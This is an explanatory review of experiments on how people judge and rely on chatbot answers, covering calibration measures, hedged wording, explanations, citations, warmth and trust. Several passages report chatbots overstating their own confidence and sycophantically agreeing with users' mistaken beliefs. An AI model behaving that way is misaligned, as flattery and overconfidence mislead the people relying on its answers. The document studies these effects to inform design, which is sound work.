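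A fairer test gives people the same task with a human adviser. When Jones and colleagues did this in their last experiment, students accepted the AI's position 83% of the time and a human's 65%. But the human advisers were other participants, who probably argued less fluently and knew less than GPT-4.5, the AI adviser in the first experiment. The gap may therefore reflect better arguments rather than special deference to machines. In another experiment, a one-line hint from the AI persuaded only 17% of students, while a conversation persuaded 42%. The hint should have worked nearly as well as the conversation if students deferred to the AI simply because it was an AI.

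The AI's track record also affected whether students followed its hints. When students received feedback, 25% followed a hint from an AI that had always been right, and 6% followed one from an AI that had always been wrong. People treat any clue this way when they can learn its value, and Shaw and Nave's participants behaved in much the same way when feedback made them reject more wrong answers. So far, the evidence is compatible with ordinary advice-taking from an adviser that is unusually fluent, always available and hard to check. An experiment could show that surrender is something more only if it gave people identical wrong answers from a human and an AI, and recorded whether they stopped thinking sooner when the answer came from the AI.

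## Experiments on whether users know how accurate the answers are

The number of wrong answers people accept doesn't show how sure they were of them. A user who accepts an answer with 55% confidence might check it before acting on it, while one who is 95% confident probably won't. Researchers therefore also ask people to rate their confidence, and compare the ratings with how often the answers are correct.

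The ratings can concern the AI in general, a single answer, or the user's own work with the AI's help. A student who works through 20 problems with a chatbot may believe that it usually gets such problems right, suspect that its answer to problem seven is wrong, and guess that she scored 16. She can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. The evidence is clearest that people are poor at judging single answers. They have also tended to overrate the AI in general and their own scores. But how far they overrate the AI depends on the model and the questions, and they overrate their scores by about as much when they work without the AI.

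### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, such as 70–80% and 80–90%, and find the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group. They then average the differences, giving larger groups more weight:

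*ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|*

An ECE of zero is perfect. The vertical bars remove the sign, so the ECE doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low.

Suppose a user gives 80% confidence to each of ten answers, seven of which are right. All ten fall into the same confidence group, so her expected calibration error (ECE) is |0.80 − 0.70|, or 0.10. She is overconfident by 10 percentage points. Her ratings also don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, since she rated every answer the same.

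Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with the area under the curve (AUC). They pair every right answer with every wrong one and find the share of pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence rating, usually counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The user above has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs, all tied, so her AUC is 0.5.

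| Ratings for ten answers, seven of them right | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for every answer | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% for each right answer, 45% for each wrong one | 0.17 | 1 |

For catching errors, discrimination matters more than calibration. A user who rates every answer at 70% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which three of the ten are wrong. If she has time to check only three, she has to pick them at random and will find 0.9 errors on average. The user in the last row has the worst ECE in the table, yet she can find every error by checking the three answers she trusts least. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) similarly argues that poor calibration leads users to misread a model's confidence score, whereas a score with no discrimination is entirely uninformative.

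### Is this answer right?

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D as its next word and scaled them to add up to 100%. The scaled probability of an answer was the model's internal confidence in it. For short trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". Chatbots don't normally display these numbers.

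In the first experiment, 122 Americans each saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations. They estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence. The table compares their estimates with that confidence and includes a later attempt to match the wording of the explanations to it.

| | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | PaLM2, multiple choice | GPT-4o, trivia |
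|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, users, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, users, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, users, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, users, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, users were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for all three models. The gap between users' calibration and the models' was less consistent. It was large on the multiple-choice questions, where users were mostly overconfident, but small for GPT-4o, where users were almost as well calibrated as the model.

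Suppose, for illustration, that one answer in five is wrong and a user checks the fifth of the answers she trusts least, finding every error among them. If she picked answers at random, she would catch 20% of all errors. With the users' AUC of 0.59, she would catch about 28%, and with the model's 0.75, about 45%. These last two figures assume that confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width. The explanations therefore gave users little help in deciding what to check, even though the model's own confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong.

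Participants knew little about the subjects. In earlier research, similar people got about 35% of such multiple-choice questions right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Participants who thought they knew more weren't much better at judging the chatbot's answers. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, those who expected to get over half the questions on a topic right had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, and there was no good evidence of a real difference.

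Users do have some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, however. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) varied how finely the display marked a model's uncertainty and found that people were significantly more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong. This is consistent with an AUC somewhat above 0.5.

### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations in three lengths and with three degrees of certainty, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest kind gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, in about nine words.

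People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. Their AUC, averaged over the three models, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with nine-word ones. The extra text raised confidence about equally for right and wrong answers.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if a model wrote "I am not sure" only when its internal confidence was low and "I am sure" only when it was high. They reused the existing ratings rather than testing such a model, keeping only those for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Users' ECE and AUC improved for all three models. In the checking example, an AUC of 0.69 would raise the share of errors caught from about 28% to 38%.

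The improvement is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 and the ECE was 0.203, so the improvement was only a little over half as large as in the table.

Asking a model to sound unsure can also change the content of its explanation. One short explanation for a physics question expressed doubt about answer A, which was right, and then gave D as the correct answer. To separate tone from content, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 rewrite their ordinary explanations in a more or less certain tone and showed them to another 81 people. After the same filtering, the AUCs were 0.678 and 0.689, so the benefit remains when the tone is changed afterward.

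Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers but did not make their own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing when to doubt the model didn't raise their accuracy because a person who suspects that answer C is wrong still has to choose among A, B and D. Outside the laboratory, that person could look the answer up, so the experiments may understate the value of knowing when to doubt.

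Wording matched to a model's confidence can also be only as informative as that confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on factual questions and finds that models' AUCs mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. At that level, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean withholding more than half of its correct ones.

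Newer models are still over-confident when they state their confidence outright, which is a different measure from their internal probabilities. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that their stated confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), all eight models tested were over-confident on MMMU-Pro, a hard test that combines text and images. Even Claude Sonnet 5 overstated its accuracy by about 10 points, and the worst model did so by almost 60. A chatbot that reported such figures without correcting them would lead users to overestimate its accuracy.

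### How good is the AI in general?

Part of the over-confidence in the multiple-choice experiments comes from the choice of questions, so it may not show that people think too well of language models in general. Steyvers and colleagues wanted questions from the whole range of the model's confidence, so they included an unusual number of hard ones. GPT-4o got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 63% and 55%. Someone with an accurate impression of how these models do on ordinary questions would have looked over-confident in the experiment.

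Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked participants directly about the AI's ability. The research was led from Aalto University in Finland and later appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*. In Study 1, 246 Americans solved 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) in a window beside each problem. They had to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem, and they never learned which of their answers were right.

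ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 right answers out of 20 over 100 runs. Participants guessed afterwards that it would have scored 17.74 on average. That average is unreliable because the guesses vary too much to all lie between 0 and 20, so a few people must have typed impossible numbers. But the guesses of the 59 participants who scored exactly 14 show no sign of this problem. They averaged 16.5 before the task, which was already too high, and working with the AI on 20 problems raised them to 17.7. Jones and colleagues' students likewise failed to notice a bad adviser when nobody told them the right answers.

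People sometimes underrate a machine, as Skitka's students did when they thought their monitoring aid was less reliable than it was. Overestimates can also shrink or reverse as models improve, even if users' guesses stay the same. If a current model got 19 of the 20 problems right, a guess of 17.7 would be too low. Better models don't remove the need to judge individual answers, because a user who correctly believes that a chatbot is right 95% of the time still has to work out which 5% to doubt.

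### How well did I do with its help?

Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants how many problems they had solved with the AI's help. In Study 1, participants solved 12.98 problems on average but estimated that they had solved 16.50. Their average was higher than the 9.45 averaged by 3,543 people who took the same test without AI in earlier research, but slightly lower than the score of ChatGPT alone.

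Study 2 repeated the test with 452 people, 207 of whom worked without AI. The researchers promised everyone a bonus for guessing their own score accurately.

| Study 2 | Average score | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

In Study 2, AI raised people's scores and their guesses of those scores by about the same amount, so people overestimated their scores by almost four points whether or not they used it. The title of Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is therefore misleading, at least as an account of Study 2. Study 1 did find a stronger tendency to overestimate among AI users, but it compared them with people from a different study. Study 2 is the better test because it recruited both groups in the same way and gave them the same incentive.

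AI also did not change how well people could tell which of their own answers were right. Participants rated their confidence after each problem. The average AUC, which measures how well those ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without it. Both groups were nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Those using AI averaged 86.0 out of 100 on right answers and 82.6 on wrong ones, while those working alone averaged 77.6 and 73.0. In the wrong-advice experiments, by contrast, access to AI raised confidence more than accuracy. The results probably differ because ChatGPT was right about two-thirds of the time in this experiment.

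The finding that drew the most attention was that participants who rated their own technical understanding of AI higher also overestimated their scores more. The correlation was weak, at 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 among AI users in Study 2, so self-rated understanding accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimates. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's press release that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but a correlation can't show that one causes the other. The researchers also didn't test what participants knew about AI, and someone who overrates her test score may well overrate her knowledge of AI too. The result does show that people who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI are not better judges of their own results with it.

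The results don't show the reversal claimed in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*. In the Dunning–Kruger effect, the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, while the strongest tend to underestimate themselves. A reversal would mean that the best performers overestimated themselves most. In Study 1, the lowest-scoring group overestimated itself more than the top group did. It averaged 10.8 and guessed 15.3, while the top group scored 16 and guessed 17.7.

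The paper itself claims only that the effect disappeared with AI, based on a statistical model that separates a general tendency to overestimate from the extra noise in weak performers' self-assessments. This extra noise appeared among people working alone but not among AI users. One likely reason is that the AI moved most scores towards 14, so there were smaller differences in performance for people to be unaware of. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) offers a similar interpretation, that a novice with AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, so she can no longer judge her own skill by the quality of the work.

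In *The Illusion of Knowing*, Chuan, Li and Sun (2026) studied 506 people assessing the accuracy of AI-generated health information. Low performers overestimated their ability and high performers underestimated it, which suggests that the usual pattern can still appear when people have to judge AI output themselves. The people who miss the most errors may therefore be the least aware that they need help.

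### How confidence affects asking for advice

Confidence also influences whether people consult an AI. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) studied this in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. Rintel and Tankelevitch work at Microsoft, which sells AI tools. In Study 1, 200 Americans planned a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before and after each task, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7. They could request advice that GPT-4 had written in advance and use as much of it as they liked.

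Participants asked for advice on 81% of the events. Those whose confidence in the AI was one standard deviation higher had about five times the odds of asking, while those whose confidence in themselves was one standard deviation higher had about one-fifth the odds. Both kinds of confidence also predicted how closely people followed the advice. Many followed it very closely. On a measure of textual similarity, 53% of the plans written with advice were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 5% of plans written without it.

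This is a reasonable way to decide when to ask, provided that both beliefs are accurate. But general beliefs about oneself and the AI don't show what is wrong with a particular piece of advice. The researchers had secretly deleted an important step from each plan GPT-4 wrote. The dinner party plan, for example, left out sending invitations. People who took advice included the missing step in 15% of their plans, compared with 30% for people who declined it. Neither kind of confidence predicted who would include the step.

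People who decline advice may be better planners, so in Study 2 the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not on two of the four events, and deleted more steps from the advice. People with advice included 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for people without it. The advice therefore caused some omissions, but most people would have left the steps out anyway. Advice also made plans more complete overall, with 55.5% of the steps in a model plan compared with 43.5% without advice. Skitka's monitoring aid similarly improved people's overall performance but made them miss more of the problems it failed to flag. ChatGPT scored the plans, so the exact percentages depend on its scoring.

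In Study 2, receiving advice from the AI also raised people's confidence in it by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with people who received none, even though the advice was flawed. Using a flawed AI had similarly raised people's opinion of it with the logic problems.

The effect on self-confidence is less clear. In Study 1, people who declined advice became surer of themselves, perhaps because they had managed without it or wanted to justify their choice. In Study 2, people who went without advice had no such gain over those who received it, which suggests that the gain in Study 1 came from choosing to decline. Colombatto and colleagues conclude from Study 2 that receiving advice boosts self-confidence, but the two groups had the same average self-confidence after planning. Advice only weakened the link between people's confidence before and after planning, so those who began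 unsure ended up somewhat surer than they would have been without advice, and those who began confident ended up somewhat less sure.

Evidence was mixed on whether advice makes self-confidence a worse guide to performance. Among people who requested advice in Study 1, the more self-confident wrote less complete plans, possibly because they cut more of the AI's suggestions. In Study 2, where advice was randomly assigned, more self-confident people wrote somewhat more complete plans, and advice did not significantly change this relationship.

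The changes did not last. When everyone planned the final event without advice, the people who had received it earlier were no more confident in themselves or in the AI than the others. However, they had seen advice on only two events, and nobody had told them what was missing from it, so the experiment is weak evidence of how confidence develops over months of regular use.

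## Experiments on what makes people trust an answer

People's confidence in an answer depends partly on how the chatbot presents it. Researchers test this by writing several versions of an answer that differ in one feature, such as tone or links, and comparing how people respond to each. A feature is useful with any chatbot if it leads people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but if it leads them to accept more of both, it is useful only when the chatbot is usually right. Some experiments don't show which effect a feature has, because they used only false answers or measured only how much people trusted the answers.

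### Hedged wording

People use phrases such as "I'm not sure" to warn one another, and they also heed these phrases in a chatbot's answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on a language model's answer to a trivia question instead of looking it up. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's".

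*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested 404 people in the United States to see whether hedges helped them catch errors. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong.

One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. In two other groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). A fourth group had no AI, and the last row of the table shows how often its answers matched the AI's.

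| | AI's right answers accepted | AI's wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% |
| Impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% |

First-person hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 15 points and did not reduce acceptance of right ones. Participants' overall accuracy rose from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues planned to compare overall accuracy but added the split between right and wrong answers later, so the figures in the table are less certain than the overall gain.

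The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so the hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong. They probably helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. A search can correct a wrong answer, and it changes nothing when it confirms a right one. Hedges would probably help less if people had no other source to consult.

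First-person hedges also seem to have made people warier of answers that had no hedge. When an unhedged answer was wrong, people in the first-person group still answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who never saw a hedge. Impersonal hedges had no such effect. Participants' comments suggest that first-person hedges led more people to doubt the AI itself, which gave them a reason to doubt all its answers, not just the hedged ones. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the hedges to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group, where people more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information.

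Another way to show uncertainty is to colour the doubtful parts of an answer. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults, who rated answers on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Orange highlighting on low-confidence passages reduced trust compared with no highlighting. Adding green highlighting to high-confidence passages made the reduction smaller but didn't eliminate it. Li and Aral measured trust and willingness to share, not whether highlighting helps people find errors.

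### Explanations and contradictions

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, which can help a reader spot a mistake but can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of earlier experiments, suggests that an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. A well-formatted document or tidy code may have the same effect.

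In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and links in the same experiment. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answer appeared alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links, or with both.

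| Answer shown with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave only an answer, people accepted more of its wrong answers than its right ones. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the false answer often seemed more plausible. The changes between rows are more informative than the absolute figures for this reason.

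Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants also rated how well Theta justified each answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Answers with an explanation but no links averaged 5.52 when right and 5.51 when wrong.

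Explanations also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions, which could have exposed errors. Participants wanted to follow up on 65% of wrong answers that had no explanation or links, but on only 28% of those with an explanation.

The explanation for a wrong answer sometimes contradicts itself. Theta's wrong answer to the Brazil question was yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions like this. Participants accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Some readers therefore noticed the contradictions, but most still accepted the answer, even though simple arithmetic or careful reading was enough to see the problem.

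ChatGPT itself produced these contradictions when the researchers asked it to justify wrong answers. The comparison therefore depends on three particular questions, which may have been easier than the others for some other reason. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment doesn't show whether a contradictory explanation would lead people to reject a right answer.

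### Links and citations

Links were the only feature in the Theta experiment that seemed to improve people's judgement of both right and wrong answers. When Theta gave no explanation, adding links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The 6-point rise could be due to chance, but the difference between the effects on right and wrong answers was statistically clear.

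Most participants, 189 out of 308, never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they had opened a link and 24% of the time if they had not. Part of this difference may be because careful people open more links. Even after opening a link, people accepted the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time.

People probably check more when they know someone is watching. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. These participants opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. People's own accounts of checking may also be unreliable. In the medical experiment, participants said they had read the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, depending on the group, but they had opened a link for only 31% to 35%. Kim and colleagues suggest that some people counted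 reading the list of links as reading the sources.

All of Theta's links led to real, relevant pages. The audits found that real chatbots often cite pages that don't support their claims, and people who never open a link can't tell when this happens.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which citations raised trust even when they had nothing to do with the answer. Each of 303 participants asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the replies from 1 to 10. The replies had zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers that displayed a web address when participants moved the mouse over them. For some participants, the researchers replaced the relevant citations with random ones from other people's questions.

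Participants trusted replies more when they included citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted replies with random citations less than those with relevant ones, but more than those with none. They looked at a citation's web address for only about 10% of the replies that had citations. The researchers had found the relevant citations by searching the web for pages that matched what ChatGPT had already written, so even these were not the actual sources of the replies.

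People reported less trust in the replies whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this as evidence that distrust leads people to check. But checking could also have reduced trust, since a participant who saw an irrelevant web address had a good reason to lower her rating.

Li and Aral compared valid references with invented or broken ones in their much larger sample, and the two kinds raised trust by similar amounts. References raised trust more among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology. The answers were the same whichever references accompanied them, so this is evidence that people gave credit to worthless references, but not that they believed more false claims.

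Higher trust ratings may not lead people to accept more errors. In the Theta experiment, people who left the links unopened accepted about 76% of wrong answers, while people who saw no links accepted about 80%. The comparison is rough because people chose whether to open the links. But there is no sign that unopened links made people more likely to accept errors, perhaps because some web addresses hinted at the right answer. An experiment with false answers and irrelevant links would better test whether bad citations increase over-reliance.

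### Conversational manner and warmth

A conversational chatbot may seem more trustworthy because it seems less like a machine. People often assume that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. Liao and Sundar call this the "negative machine heuristic" in *Chat but Verify* and argue that a chatty reply weakens it, which removes one reason for doubt.

An experiment published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in 2026 had 477 participants who believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. Penn State University's account of the study, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), gives the example of a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating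 cancer. Participants found the false information more credible when the style was more conversational.

Liao and Sundar also tested a verification tool that let people see whether evidence supported the answer. Some participants could press a button to check the answer, and others had to press it before continuing. A third group saw only a small warning icon, and a fourth saw neither. Nearly half of those who had the choice checked the answer. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button.

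Some people who pressed the optional button may have already doubted the answer. A bigger limitation is that every answer was false, so any tool that made people more sceptical would have looked helpful. Including some true answers would have shown whether the tool helped people tell true answers from false ones or just made them doubt everything.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested how people responded to both right and wrong chatbot answers. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions that chatbots often get wrong, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. An embedded chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered three of the questions correctly for each person. Participants could also search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

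About half of the participants used a chatbot with a warm tone. Its answers had the same content as the neutral ones, but they began "Amazing question!", included emojis and ended with a friendly offer to say more. These participants had about twice the odds of accepting a wrong answer as those with the neutral chatbot, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03).

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth had a significant effect only when the chatbot was wrong. But the odds of participants accepting a right answer were also about 1.9 times as high with the warm chatbot, a result that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The two effects are nearly the same size, so warmth probably makes people more likely to accept answers in general, not just wrong ones. The evidence for any effect is weak, because the result for all answers combined was also not significant. The neutral chatbot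 may have been too warm for a clear comparison, since participants rated its warmth 4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the warm one.

Other research on chatbots' manner is mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. Blanchard and colleagues' review includes a quiz experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2025) titled *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*. Politeness, warmth and extroversion are different traits, and it would be a mistake to assume that every pleasant manner causes over-reliance.

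### Differences between users

In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, whether people checked the chatbot depended far more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 never opened any. People were no more likely to open one when the chatbot was wrong.

Trust was the best predictor of checking. Participants whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher had about one-fifteenth the odds of opening an ordinary website. The effect looks so large partly because most people checked either every time or never. In Pyae's survey, trust and double-checking were almost uncorrelated, but the survey relied on people's own accounts, which are weaker evidence than recorded website visits.

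The paper calls this the effect of "prior" trust, but the researchers measured trust after the questions. A participant who checked the chatbot and found three errors might well have reported lower trust as a result. The measured link between trust and checking is strong, but its direction is therefore uncertain.

People who trusted the chatbot more accepted more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones, by similar amounts. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected both kinds of answer more often. Their judgments of difficulty were a poor guide to the chatbot's errors, which is unsurprising given how unevenly chatbots perform.

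Participants rated their familiarity with seven topics related to AI and chatbots. Those who reported more knowledge were no more likely to check the chatbot's answers, but when the chatbot was wrong, their odds of answering correctly rose by about 50% with each standard deviation of additional knowledge. Yazan and colleagues suggest that knowledge helps people evaluate what they find.

However, more knowledgeable people were not significantly less likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer. Each question had four options, so someone could reject the chatbot's answer and choose another wrong one. Knowledge may have helped people choose the right alternative more than it helped them notice the error. The knowledge measure also relied on self-ratings, which may partly reflect general confidence.

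Participants who thought they knew more about a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it. The questions had tempting wrong answers, so a little knowledge may have made the chatbot's mistake seem right. For example, someone who vaguely remembers that elephants can recognise themselves in mirrors may accept that they were the first non-primates shown to do so, although the correct answer is bottlenose dolphins.

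Opening a larger number of ordinary websites didn't make people more accurate in this experiment. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so a quick search could easily turn up another page with the same mistake. People who used other AI tools more tended to be more accurate. But individuals were no more accurate on questions where they used these tools more than they usually did, so the tools may not have caused the difference.

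### Agreement with the user

Chatbots sometimes agree with whatever the user says, a tendency known as sycophancy. Suppose a traveller asks, "The limit is 10 kilograms, isn't it?", and the chatbot says yes because she suggested it. She may think she has two independent opinions when she has only her own, and she sees no disagreement that might lead her to check. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Elsweiler and colleagues (2025) in which people failed to fact-check results that confirmed their beliefs.

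Sycophancy does harm only when the user is wrong, because it gives her a new reason to keep her mistake. Experiments that use the strict definition of over-reliance don't count this harm, because that definition requires the user to change her mind.

These experiments give only indirect evidence that sycophancy increases trust, because none of them varied how readily the chatbot agreed with its users. The participants who felt familiar with a topic may have accepted more wrong answers because those answers confirmed their beliefs, but the researchers didn't record what they believed beforehand. Agreement can also make people suspicious, as it did for the participant in Pyae's survey who distrusted the chatbot's quick apology. People can also trust a chatbot that disagrees with them, as many students did when Jones and colleagues' adviser argued against their right answers and changed their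 minds.

Researchers could directly test how a chatbot's agreement affects people's confidence by asking them for their own answers first, then randomly assigning the chatbot to agree or disagree, with equally good arguments. Half of the people should begin with a wrong answer, so that researchers can see whether agreement makes people surer of their right beliefs, their wrong ones or both.

### An organisation's name

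A traveller may trust an airline's chatbot more than a general one because she expects the airline to know its own baggage rules. She may also expect the airline to honour what the chatbot says. Blanchard and colleagues describe the 2024 Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the website.

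Researchers don't know whether the name on a chatbot makes people accept more of its errors. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors and advice, and concluded that data on chatbots backed by organisations are rare and the effect of a branded interface is "understudied". They suggest that marketing may undo the effect of an organisation's own warnings. If a company calls its assistant reliable, customers may assume that someone has already checked the answers. This is plausible, but the review doesn't test it.

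Labels can affect how people respond to identical text. Li and Aral showed people the same information labeled as either AI search results or traditional search results. People were less willing to share it when it was labeled as AI. They also trusted it less on average, but this difference was not significant in one of the additional checks. The comparison doesn't show how people would respond to a hospital's or bank's name.

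Approval from other users also increases trust. In the same experiment, some answers came with a made-up percentage, chosen at random, of users who had found them helpful. People trusted an answer more when that percentage was between 65% and 95% than when it was between 5% and 35%. Public ratings of a chatbot's answers could therefore spread misplaced trust, because users who believe a wrong answer may well rate it as helpful.

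### When users like features that mislead them

Companies have a reason to give chatbots features that users like, even if those features make errors harder to catch. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer detailed explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest this is why chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked. In their experiment, explanations made participants more satisfied and confident whether or not the answer was right.

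First-person hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers in the medical experiment, but they also lowered people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. One participant called the system "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges didn't lower willingness to use the system, but they didn't clearly reduce errors either. A company that chose between the two based on user preference would therefore choose the kind that is less effective at reducing errors.

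Blanchard and colleagues describe a shopping experiment in which participants found an AI search tool more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how well a chatbot informs people. A company that relies on satisfaction scores could make its chatbot more misleading without intending to.

Some features avoid this conflict between what users like and what helps them. Relevant links made participants more satisfied with Theta's answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Companies can also lose customers who discover expensive mistakes, but this gives them a reason to prevent only the mistakes that customers notice. Microsoft, where four of the five researchers behind the medical experiment worked, now includes first-person hedges in its design guidance. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises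 designers to test them with real users.

### The cost of too much doubt

Removing every feature that makes people trust a chatbot would also make them reject right answers. The Theta experiment gives a rough idea of the cost. For a chatbot that is right 90% of the time,

*share of questions people get right = 0.9 × share of right answers accepted + 0.1 × share of wrong answers rejected*

If people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would get 63% of questions right with answers alone, 69% with links, 72% with explanations and 74% with both. Explanations would lead people to accept more wrong answers, but would keep them from rejecting a right answer in many more cases. Links alone would beat links with explanations only if the chatbot was right less than about 57% of the time.

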